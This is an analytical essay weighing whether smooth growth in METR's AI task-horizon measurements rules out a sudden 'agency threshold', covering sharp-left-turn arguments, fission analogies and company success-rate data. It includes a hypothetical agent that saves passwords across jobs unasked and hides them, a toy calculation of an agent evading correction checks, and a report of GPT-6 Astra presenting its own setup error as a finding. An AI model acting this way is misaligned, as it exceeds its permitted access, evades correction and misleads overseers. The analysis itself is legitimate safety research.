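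Newer measurements have ruled out the paper's sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point, which for this one was mid-2025, when the best horizons were a little under two hours. Its ceiling must therefore lie between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that within weeks of the paper's appearance, and even the bottom of its interval is higher. The paper's more elaborate model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language ability by another for reasoning, tracked METR's forecast until about July 2026 and then fell below it. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5 would have given a horizon of about ten hours by the autumn of 2026, but by then the best agents were finishing verifiable tasks that take people a working week. The data of early 2026 were compatible with a plateau because they were compatible with many different curves, and the growth measured afterward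 was faster than the old exponential.

### How smoothness depends on the unit

Whether a step counts as a jump also depends on the scale. A graph of horizons has only a few dozen points, and stretching part of the vertical axis can turn a small gap into a big one without changing the order of the models. Human time is a sensible unit if equal ratios of time mean roughly equal gains for an AI model.

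Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve f, the same for all models, and let the data determine its shape. The log-odds of success for model j on a task of length t become

α_j − β f(log₂ t)

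where α_j is the model's ability and β is a slope that all models share. They compared the two approaches on families of tasks that the fit had not seen, and the flexible curve came out ahead on all twelve measures of accuracy they used.

The curve f was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that the typical half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI models than the typical two-minute task. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases cover the same distance on METR's graph.

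Under their formula, a model's 50% horizon is the task length h at which f(log₂ h) = α_j/β. Where f is flat, tasks of different lengths are nearly equal in difficulty, so a small gain in ability can make the horizon jump. Where f is steep, a jump in ability may look like ordinary growth in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian caution that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the straight-line relation seen in shorter ones. If f flattened again at 40 hours, an ordinary gain in ability could make a model's horizon several times longer than its predecessor's, and an observer might mistake this for an agency threshold.

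They also plotted the abilities α_j directly, rescaled to the same axis but not converted to human time. These nearly matched the horizons from METR's kind of curve, and matched them more closely than the horizons from their own improved model did. METR's graph is thus a good picture of steady growth in general ability on these tasks, even where its conversion to minutes and hours is off.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI model is still more reliable than the people METR timed, whose success rate also falls on longer tasks. On this definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The same models and test results can support both figures, so a claim that growth has been steady needs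 to specify the measure.

Gregory Lewis (2026), whom Nguyen and Fithian list among the critics of METR's method, takes the objection further, arguing that capability has no good scale at all because nobody has a clear idea of what being twice as good at chess would mean, and general intelligence is harder to put on a scale than chess. He would rather track particular effects in the world, because benchmarks may miss whatever separates doing well on a test from doing the job.

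If Lewis is right, the smoothness of the curve is a fact about human time on software tasks and has no deeper meaning. That seriously limits what anyone can infer about agency, including people who expect a sudden change, because they also have to say on what scale it would be sudden. Human time still has at least one advantage over an arbitrary score, because people can use it directly when planning which work to hand over to an AI agent.

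### Whether the method produces the straight line

A more technical objection is that METR's method makes an exponential trend inevitable. METR uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in its formula, and it spreads its tasks over lengths from a second to many hours. Steady gains in the number of tasks passed therefore become steady doublings of the horizon.

Suppose a suite has ten tasks in each doubling of length, starting at one minute, and an agent passes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. An agent that passes 40 tasks then has a horizon of 16 minutes, one that passes 50 has 32 minutes, and one that passes 60 has 64. If each new agent passes ten more tasks than the last, the horizon doubles every time.

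If the same three agents take a suite with one task for every whole number of minutes, they pass 16, 32 and 64 tasks, and their horizons are the same as before. The spacing of the tasks determines whether the raw score rises in a straight line, but not the length at which an agent stops succeeding, as long as the suite has enough tasks on both sides of that length.

The choice of an S-shaped formula also matters little. One reply to *How to game the METR plot* said that many different curves describe success against task length reasonably well, and that the exponential trend appears with all of them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a collection of mathematical programming puzzles to compare METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave very similar rankings of the models and horizons of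 the same order of magnitude. METR's fits without any formula, such as the rolling average, gave Opus 4.6 a horizon within the same factor of about 1.5 as the others.

The method requires that the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI models fail it. On METR's software tasks it is a strong predictor, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. It may not be in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a weak connection between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that it doubted whether the horizon was a sound measure there.

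## What an agency threshold would be

People use "agency threshold" for at least three claims. Some mean that something inside the system starts to work differently. Others mean that the system can suddenly do many kinds of task that its predecessors could not. The phrase can also mean that ability grows evenly but passes a point, such as being able to evade correction, after which outcomes are very different. A person can hold any one of these claims without the others, and they lead to different expectations about the horizon curve.

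### A change of mechanism

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about AI systems smarter than people. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in domains far outside their training and can reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees can't. He expects alignment, the system's disposition to do what its developers want, to fail at the same point. In a follow-up post, he describes the system as sliding into a "capabilities well". The image suggests that training moves the system slowly over level ground until it reaches the edge of a hollow, and then it slides in on its own.

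Many arguments for such a turn draw on human evolution, which slowly built brains that could learn much faster than evolution could change them. By analogy, training might build something inside an AI model that gains abilities faster than training can add them. Quintin Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, concede a limit to it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that language and science transformed human life but need not act as thresholds for AI, because AI models have had some knowledge of both from the start.

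A change of mechanism can affect the horizon curve in different ways. If the new mechanism is better at the tasks in the suite from the beginning, the curve jumps. If its main advantage is that it learns faster, later models improve more quickly and the curve gets steeper. If it only matches the old mechanism at first, the curve does not show the change.

When developers began releasing reasoning models such as o1-preview in late 2024, the change in how models work showed up in measures of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares growth curves on four such measures, including the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, with data from 2023 onward. On three of the four, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher, and their line rose about two to three times as fast. This supports the view that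 a new mechanism would show up in the data, although developers built reasoning models to do better on hard problems, and an agency threshold could come without anyone aiming for it.

### A sudden widening of ability

The usual example of a sudden widening is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the human brain is mostly a chimpanzee brain made three or four times larger, with no extra engineering module. It grew by small steps, yet humans went to the moon. One explanation they offer is that several abilities each had to become good enough before the whole could work, so there was a large gain when the last one "clicks into place".

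This is an integration jump, a sudden gain that comes when separately improving skills begin to work together as one general planner. Suppose that a long project needs five skills: dividing the goal into steps, remembering what has already failed, noticing errors, changing the plan, and recognizing when the work is finished. If each skill works with probability p, independently of the others, the agent completes the project with probability

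P = p⁵

The agent succeeds 3% of the time when p = 0.5, 33% when p = 0.8, and 77% when p = 0.95. Over that range p nearly doubles, while joint success rises about twenty-five-fold. This growth is steep but continuous, and joint success crosses 50% when p is about 0.87.

An agent's success rate can jump when it gains a missing skill. If a task needs five skills and the agent has four that work 95% of the time but lacks the fifth entirely, success stays at zero however good the four become. When the fifth arrives at the same 95%, success jumps to 77%. If it had arrived while the other four were still at 50%, success would have risen only to 6%. The jump is therefore larger the more the other skills improve before the missing one arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may still be missing long-term memory and continuous learning.

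The effect on the horizon depends on how many tasks need the missing skill. If every task in the suite needed it, no agent would have a horizon to measure. Suppose instead that one task in five needs it, at every length, and that success on the other tasks follows METR's kind of curve with a slope like GPT-5's, where β is 0.8. Before the skill arrives, overall success is 50% at the length where the agent completes 62.5% of the tasks within its reach. Once it has the skill, it completes 62.5% of all tasks at that length, and its horizon grows by a factor of

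(0.625 / 0.375)^(1/0.8) ≈ 1.9

This is a little less than one doubling, and METR's margins of error for its strongest agents have been wide enough to hide it. If two tasks in five need the skill, the factor is about 7.5, or nearly three doublings in a single release. That would be hard to miss if the suite had enough long tasks. If no task needs the skill, the curve does not move. This could be the case for a skill that matters mainly for open-ended work, because METR's tasks come with full instructions and no history.

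People who expect gradual arrival doubt that important skills are ever missing altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. In the toy case, the earlier version would have a poor fifth skill. An agent that keeps crude notes may have a memory that works 20% of the time, and a later one may reach 50%. If the other four skills are at 95% and memory eventually reaches 95% too, joint success rises from zero to 16%, 41% and then 77%, in three smaller steps instead of one leap. Developers have a reason to release each version, because each is more useful than the last.

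The online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* asks whether humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because evolution took an odd path or because small changes in minds make enormous differences in usefulness, and attributes the first view to Christiano. It also gives the example of a physicist who has learned a lot of mathematics for physics and then learns abstract algebra much faster than a beginner would. Her algebra would seem to jump even though her physics had improved steadily. A skill that nobody has been developing can therefore rise suddenly because it draws on skills that have grown steadily. Developers now train agents directly on long tasks, so a jump in agency is less likely than it would be if they ignored it.

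Agents can also gain ability suddenly by becoming more reliable, without acquiring a missing skill. Benjamin Todd, in *The most important graph in AI right now*, suggests that agents may become reliable enough to act indefinitely, since it is hard to say what an AI that can do multi-month tasks would lack for multi-year ones. He expects the trend line to bend upward as agents approach that point, and thinks the bend may have begun in 2024. A threshold set by a missing skill would not be preceded by such a bend.

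### A line in consequences

A system can also become dangerous quickly while its abilities grow at a steady pace. Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to make this point in reply to people who find METR's curve reassuring. Each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to an average of k new neutrons. Over a thousand rounds, a thousand neutrons die out almost completely if k is 0.99 but become about 21 million if k is 1.01. The physics is the same in both cases, and k differs by only 2%.

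Fission can also give advance warning. Below the threshold, a single neutron starts a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, or ten at k = 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and a thousand at 0.999. A plot of k would be smooth, but the neutron count would climb steeply before the runaway reaction began. The analogy therefore supports a hidden threshold only if people measure the wrong quantity.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives the example of a ruler who believes that his general can never stage a coup, because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup. Tests of the general's loyalty before that day are a poor guide to his behavior after it, because a coup was not yet an option.

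The arithmetic of the five skills could apply to evading correction. Suppose an agent must get past twenty independent checks to avoid correction, and its chance of failing each one halves every 3.6 months, the pace at which horizons have recently doubled. If it fails each check 20% of the time, it gets past all twenty about 1% of the time. Over the next four halvings, that figure rises to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Evasion goes from rare to normal in a little over fourteen months, with no jump in the agent's performance on any single check. The horizon curve would not show this change, but a team that tested evasion directly could track it.

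The objections concern how much people can learn before the line. The LessWrong discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects several of them ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement). The philosopher William MacAskill argues there that people need not align a superintelligence in one step, because they can align a system slightly below human level, use it to help align the next, and so on. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often confuses two claims. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He thus accepts that the consequences change at the line, but disputes how different the systems on either side of it are.

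The general in Bensinger's story also has to want power, or come to want it, because a large army doesn't by itself make a general disloyal. Anyone who fears an agency threshold therefore has to assume something about the agent's goals as well as its abilities. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects that scheming is "an assumption, not a fact". Even a perfect measure of ability would not settle whether an agent would scheme.

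### Who holds which version

Yudkowsky and Soares defend all three claims, but they need only the one about consequences. In their supplement, they answer "Probably" to the question of whether AI will cross critical thresholds. They accept that METR's exponential looks incremental but deny that this makes progress tame, and they say that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. They also say that their argument about extinction doesn't depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think a sudden change in mechanism or ability would mainly shorten the time left to act.

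Critics often read Yudkowsky and Soares differently. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose review of the book is quoted in the LessWrong discussion, thinks they imagine a single AI that "wakes up" too fast for anyone to notice. But Bensinger points out that the book's disaster story assumes AI progress stalls at around human level. He also says more about trend lines than they do, and thinks a trend line usually predicts progress for a few years, until something changes and another line works better. Even a line that holds doesn't show where on it particular practical abilities will appear.

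Bensinger accepts that AI often advances in steps that look large up close but add up to a fairly smooth curve. His example was o3's results on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, and he guessed that the next might be the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem posed in 1859. A large step in mathematics would fit his account but would not be evidence of agency.

Christiano, who founded the research center where METR began, is the best-known advocate of gradual arrival. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as expecting "merely very powerful" AI, enough for about 50% economic growth, to come before "incredibly powerful" AI, enough for 100%. He expects the gap between them to be years, probably. Under the post's definition, progress can be very fast, with only a short gap between the two, and still be continuous, as long as ability rises without sudden jumps.

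Yudkowsky and Christiano argued the matter at length in 2021, starting from Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. They found it hard to name a near-term event on which they disagreed, but settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano added that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%.

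AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under his post. Bensinger cites the lost bet as a reason to distrust smooth forecasts, but it's weak evidence about METR's curve, which had six years of data behind it when METR published it. Christiano had written in advance that the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. The outcome also favored Yudkowsky's view by only a factor of two, since he had thought it about twice as likely as Christiano had.

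Christiano set out these views before that curve existed, and MacAskill has made the gradualist case since. In 2025 MacAskill wrote that sudden, large leaps in intelligence "now look unlikely", though he thought AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence within months or years. Replying to Bensinger, he said his best guess was three to five years' worth of progress in a single year once AI fully automates AI research, with a 10 to 20% chance of a much larger explosion. A gradualist can therefore expect the horizon curve to bend sharply upward, so a change in slope alone would not settle the dispute.

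### An agent that stays on the trend

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false, even when the curve shows nothing unusual. Suppose a company releases an agent with an eighty-hour horizon 3.6 months after one with a forty-hour horizon, exactly on trend. A firm uses it for many separate jobs. Earlier agents finished each job and stopped, but this one, without being asked, saves passwords it comes across because they may be useful later, and three weeks afterward it uses one in an unrelated job. It is the first agent to pursue its own subgoals across tasks.

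METR's test would not pick this up, because nothing an agent saves in one run reaches the next.

Whether the mechanism has changed depends on where the new behavior comes from. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines developers making a few small additions to an existing model, such as a loop that keeps it running, a store of long-term memories and a prompt that helps it use them. The model would be no smarter, but it could become "agenty overnight". In the password case, the company could test this by giving the older model the same memory and jobs. If the older model also began to collect passwords, the new behavior would come from the memory and wouldn't require a change in kind inside the model. If it didn't, a change inside the model would be more likely, though a difference in training could still have made an old tendency stronger.

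The example does not yet show a sudden widening of ability. The new agent completes the tasks that the trend predicted, and saving passwords may not help it with anything else. To show a wider range of ability, it would have to finish projects that span many jobs and that the older agent could not finish with the same tools. A firm could test this, for example, by having both agents reorganize its suppliers over two months.

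As for consequences, the firm has to ask whether it can still correct the agent. If its staff find the saved passwords in the logs, delete them and retrain the agent, then the agent has not crossed the threshold, and the failure is the early, weak kind that gradualists expect. If the agent has learned to keep the passwords where nobody looks, it may have crossed the threshold while its task horizon was exactly what forecasters had predicted. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely others will supervise them. The same model could therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on whether the firm reads its logs.

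## Whether horizons on test tasks measure agency

The password-saving agent could stay on the trend because a task horizon and agency are different quantities. A smooth horizon curve is still good evidence about agency if the two usually rise together. But if they don't rise together on open-ended work, agency could change a great deal while the curve stayed smooth.

### Why long tasks seem to need agency

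A researcher at METR describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI agents can replace with a 50% success rate. Each hour of serial labor builds on the hours before it, so an agent has to keep pursuing the goal, remember what it has tried and use that to choose its next step.

One of METR's current tests, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agent has to come up with changes itself, run the experiments, read the results and decide which changes to keep. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results a program can check quickly. It based this judgment mainly on this test and on information from Anthropic.

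Long tasks also give an agent more time to go wrong, so a long horizon seems to require the ability to recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent makes λ mistakes per hour of human time, each serious enough to ruin the task, and notices and repairs a share r of them. If the mistakes come at random, the 50% horizon is

T = ln 2 / (λ(1 − r))

If an agent makes six mistakes an hour and repairs none of them, its horizon is about seven minutes. If it repairs nine in ten, the horizon rises to 69 minutes. For the horizon to reach a forty-hour week at the same rate of mistakes, the agent would have to repair 99.7% of them, and it could hardly do that without repeatedly checking its work against the goal.

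The same formula also shows a weakness in the argument, because the horizon depends only on the rate of unrepaired mistakes. An agent that made one mistake every 58 hours and never repaired any would have a forty-hour horizon too. It could do this through skill alone, by knowing its field so well that it rarely made mistakes. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks partly support this possibility.

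Memory of published answers could have the same effect, because an agent that recalls a solution doesn't need to plan, however long the task takes a person. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's first suite. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were themselves public.

Human time is also an imperfect sign of how much planning a task involves. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may be partly why tasks between two and thirty minutes long differ so little in difficulty for AI models. A month-long software project, meanwhile, often consists of dozens of smaller jobs that several people could do at once. METR tries to count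 only work that belongs together, but tasks that can't be divided are harder to find at longer lengths.

### What the test tasks leave out

METR itself listed five ways the tasks in its first suite differed from real work, and Witkin quotes them at length. In those tasks, a program scores every result. The agent doesn't interact with other agents, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and seldom suffers lasting damage from a single mistake. Its environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

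These conditions make agency less necessary. In a setting that never changes by itself, an agent can often follow its first plan to the end. If mistakes do no lasting harm, it can start again after one, which takes much less judgment than repairing a live system while customers are using it.

If METR turned the payroll fault from the first section into a test task, the agent's files would have to include the second program, which nobody had mentioned, or no one could solve the task. The instructions would state what counts as a repair, and a scoring program would check that the duplicate payments had stopped. The agent would still have to debug the code, perhaps for hours, but it would no longer have to suspect a cause outside the material it was given or work out what the company wanted.

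METR tried to measure the effect of such differences by rating its tasks on sixteen factors of "messiness". On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result. The newest model in that comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was under an hour. The messier tasks may also have been longer on average, so the low success rate may partly reflect their length. METR still reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

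Developers' training methods probably widen the gap between test and real-world performance. Developers use reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, so any task that METR can score automatically is also the kind they can train on. As METR's researcher points out, a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance, which is hard. The horizon curve may therefore track growth in the skills that are easiest to train.

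The researcher also asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an agent can replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project with no guidance. METR's tasks included no interaction with a person, so its data cannot show which reading is right. The difference between the two readings is close to what people mean by an agency threshold, because an agent that needs a manager to notice when the project is going wrong is pursuing the manager's long-range goal in short pieces.

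### Horizons outside software

If the horizon mostly measured a general ability to plan and persist, an agent's horizon should be similar wherever it works. METR found roughly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. That is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months of growth at 3.6 months per doubling. A METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

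Poor perception accounts for part of the shortfall. An agent that misreads a button will fail however well it plans, so a short horizon in visual computer use is weak evidence of poor planning. A horizon therefore depends on both planning and the other skills a field requires, and a model can gain those other skills without getting better at pursuing goals. Better vision could raise the computer-use horizon fiftyfold in a year, and someone who saw only that curve could mistake the rise for a jump in agency.

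In some sets of tasks, length hardly predicts success. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate in SWE-Lancer, its collection of paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should roughly follow the hours a job takes. METR's researcher does not know why. These are software jobs, so the explanation can't be that the field is unfamiliar to language models.

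### METR's judgment tasks

A program cannot check the result of a judgment task, such as choosing a research direction. Even on software tasks, METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when someone judges the whole result than when an algorithm scores it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model's progress was roughly on trend, but that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

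In November, Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks related to AI research. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of them useful. The models' ratings on evaluation design had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. METR apparently rates designs on more than whether its staff would use them.

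In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) used a test of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September. According to Epoch AI, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, collected 560 texts that each defend a position in a field such as decision theory or philosophy, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs. Experts can tell a strong objection from a weak one even when the underlying question has no agreed answer. But there are only 2,140 ratings in all, and most arguments have just one or two, so the scores depend partly on the views of individual experts.

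Anthropic presents LMCA alongside two other benchmarks of conceptual reasoning and says that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can check by experiment or mathematics. MIT Technology Review attributes this to training, since reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Judgment is different from agency. Rating an argument takes one careful reading and no plan, and a poor judge of philosophy can still pursue an ambition for thirty years. An agent with bad judgment could also be persistent and spend months on a harmful project. A low LMCA score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is below an agency threshold. Evaluation design is more relevant, because the designer has to decide what is worth finding out before working towards it. In METR's software tasks, the instructions already specify the goal.

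### Success rates inside companies

Companies that use agents every day can see how well the agents do on work that wasn't designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

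The October figure implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, if success falls with task length about as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. On METR's third suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, roughly seventeen times longer. OpenAI acknowledges the gap and reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

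The research group Epoch AI ran a similar but smaller test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every result would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard.

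One failure in Epoch's test reflected a lack of agency more than a lack of skill. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The programming error was small, but the agent didn't check whether its own setup had caused the strange result. A person who cared about the purpose of the experiment would probably have suspected the setup at once.

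Other failures in the same test had less to do with agency. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Epoch has removed a simpler chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try and the staff now partly automate that step. Real work requires a mix of taste, context and persistence, so we can't tell from a low success rate which of them an agent lacks.

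### Naam's comparison and the replies

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that benchmark-based horizons badly overstate what agents can do. In his comparison of horizons at 80% success, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's models is 33 times their horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and for Google's models it is 41 times. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

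In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which concerns his benchmark figures. He derived these by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into task horizons instead of using METR's measurements. Any error in the conversion therefore affects the ratio. Comparing OpenAI's 46% success rate with METR's result for GPT-6 Astra avoids the index and still gives a roughly seventeenfold gap at 50% success.

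Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could affect a second comparison Naam makes, between the companies' internal horizons and a benchmark estimate for the best models available on September 1, which gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. A lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he wants it to do so.

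The third objection, about impossible tasks, is more serious. Researchers may give an agent tasks that nobody could complete as described, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's, that cuts its 80% horizon by a factor of nearly six, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.6. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon.

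Naam's numbers are consistent with an effect of this kind. His ratios imply that OpenAI's internal horizon is about twelve minutes at 80% success and a little over two hours at 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore more than eleven times the 80% horizon, whereas METR's tests usually give a factor of four to six. If about one job in nine were impossible, that would be enough to produce the difference. So would a similar share of jobs that were possible but that the agent could not do, however short they were, for example because it lacked access to a system or a colleague's knowledge.

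The choice of whose time to count may explain still more. Contractors were five to eighteen times slower on METR's own code. If METR's newcomers are slower than OpenAI's researchers by the same factor, and OpenAI's estimates of human time assume those researchers, a job that OpenAI counts as two hours long might be ten to thirty-six hours long by METR's method. That alone could account for most of the factor of seventeen, and the same agents would have very different horizons on the two scales without any difference in agency.

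### Smoothness on checkable work and on open-ended work

A constant gap between test tasks and real work, whatever its cause, wouldn't affect the argument about smoothness. One reader similarly replied to Witkin that the steady exponential growth matters more than the hours on METR's vertical axis. That argument depends on whether horizons on the two kinds of work grow at the same rate.

OpenAI's figures suggest that horizons on researchers' own jobs have grown about as fast as horizons on test tasks, at least at 50% success. Success on jobs of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9. If success falls with task length at the rates METR usually finds, the horizon doubled every 3.7 to 4.6 months, close to the 3.6 months that METR measured on its own suite. The estimate is rough, because researchers may have handed over harder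 jobs as the agents improved, or learned which jobs to keep for themselves. The slower growth that Naam found was in the 80% horizon, which a fixed share of impossible jobs would hold down even as the agents improved.

How much the smooth curve counts against a threshold therefore depends on what crossing the threshold would change. An integration jump should make an agent much better at long verifiable tasks, because these also need planning, memory and recovery from mistakes. If METR's suite has enough long tasks, such a jump should appear in its data as a rise well above the trend. No such rise has appeared so far, which is evidence that no released model has made a large integration jump.

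Smooth growth is much weaker evidence against a threshold in choosing goals, noticing that a project has lost its purpose, or acting well where nobody has defined success. METR's instructions define success in advance, so an agent could get much better at these things and gain little on the suite. It could also gain steadily on the suite without getting better at them, as developers trained it on more automatically scored tasks.

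There is also no growth curve for open-ended work. METR has ratings of evaluation design from two dates a year apart, and OpenAI has published two success rates for its two-to-four-hour tasks. Two points fit steady growth, a single leap, or a long standstill followed by a late rise. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. People who use smooth growth in task horizons to rule out a threshold in open-ended agency are assuming that progress there has also been smooth, but nobody has measured it often enough to know.

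## The argument from smooth growth, premise by premise

The case against an agency threshold, written out in full, needs five premises:

1. An agent's task horizon rises with its agency.
2. An agent that crossed an agency threshold would therefore have a horizon far above the trend.
3. METR's measurements would have revealed such a jump anywhere between GPT-2's two seconds and GPT-6 Astra's working week.
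4. They have not revealed one.
5. Growth beyond a working week will resemble the growth before it.

If all five hold, no agency threshold lies ahead.

The first four premises hold only in part. Long verifiable tasks do require planning and recovery from mistakes, but an agent can also lengthen its horizon through skill alone. The horizon would jump if agents gained a missing skill that many test tasks need, but probably not if only their goals or their ability to evade correction changed. METR would have noticed a large jump in the middle of a task suite's range, but could have missed a fivefold jump at the top. No released model has stayed far above the trend line, although the doubling time has roughly halved.

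Even if all four were fully true, they would rule out a threshold only over the range of horizons that agents have already reached. The conclusion is about longer horizons, so the argument depends mostly on the premise that growth will continue as before.

### What sixteen doublings without a jump are worth

It takes about 16 doublings to get from GPT-2's task horizon of two seconds to a forty-hour working week. A forty-year career, at 2,000 hours a year, comes to 80,000 hours, which is 2,000 times as long as the week, or about 11 more doublings. An agent that could complete a project as long as a human career would therefore have a task horizon about 27 doublings longer than GPT-2's.

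Suppose somebody gives even odds that an agency threshold lies somewhere in those 27 doublings and, if it does, thinks each doubling equally likely to contain it. If there is no threshold, agents were certain to get through the first 16 without crossing one. If there is a threshold, the chance that it lies in the remaining 11 is 11/27, or 41%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these two chances:

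new odds = old odds × (11/27) / 1 ≈ 1 × 0.41

Odds of 0.41 to 1 are a probability of 29%, so the record should move this person from 50% to 29%. Someone who began at 90% would move to 79%, and someone who began at 10% would move to 4%. The evidence is modest, about as strong as the evidence that a coin has two heads after it lands heads once.

The calculation assumes that METR's data would certainly have shown a crossing. To drop that assumption, let s be the share of the threshold's probability that lies in the range already covered, and v the chance that a crossing there would have been visible. Then

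new odds = old odds × (1 − s × v)

In the worked case, s is 16/27 and v is 1. If half of all possible thresholds would have left no mark on the horizon, v is 0.5, and the person who began at 50% ends at 41%. Doubts about whether the horizon tracks agency, whether a crossing would make it jump and whether METR would notice all lower v. Opinions about where a threshold could lie determine s, and they change the answer far more:

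| Where a threshold could lie | Share already covered (s) | 50% becomes (with v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
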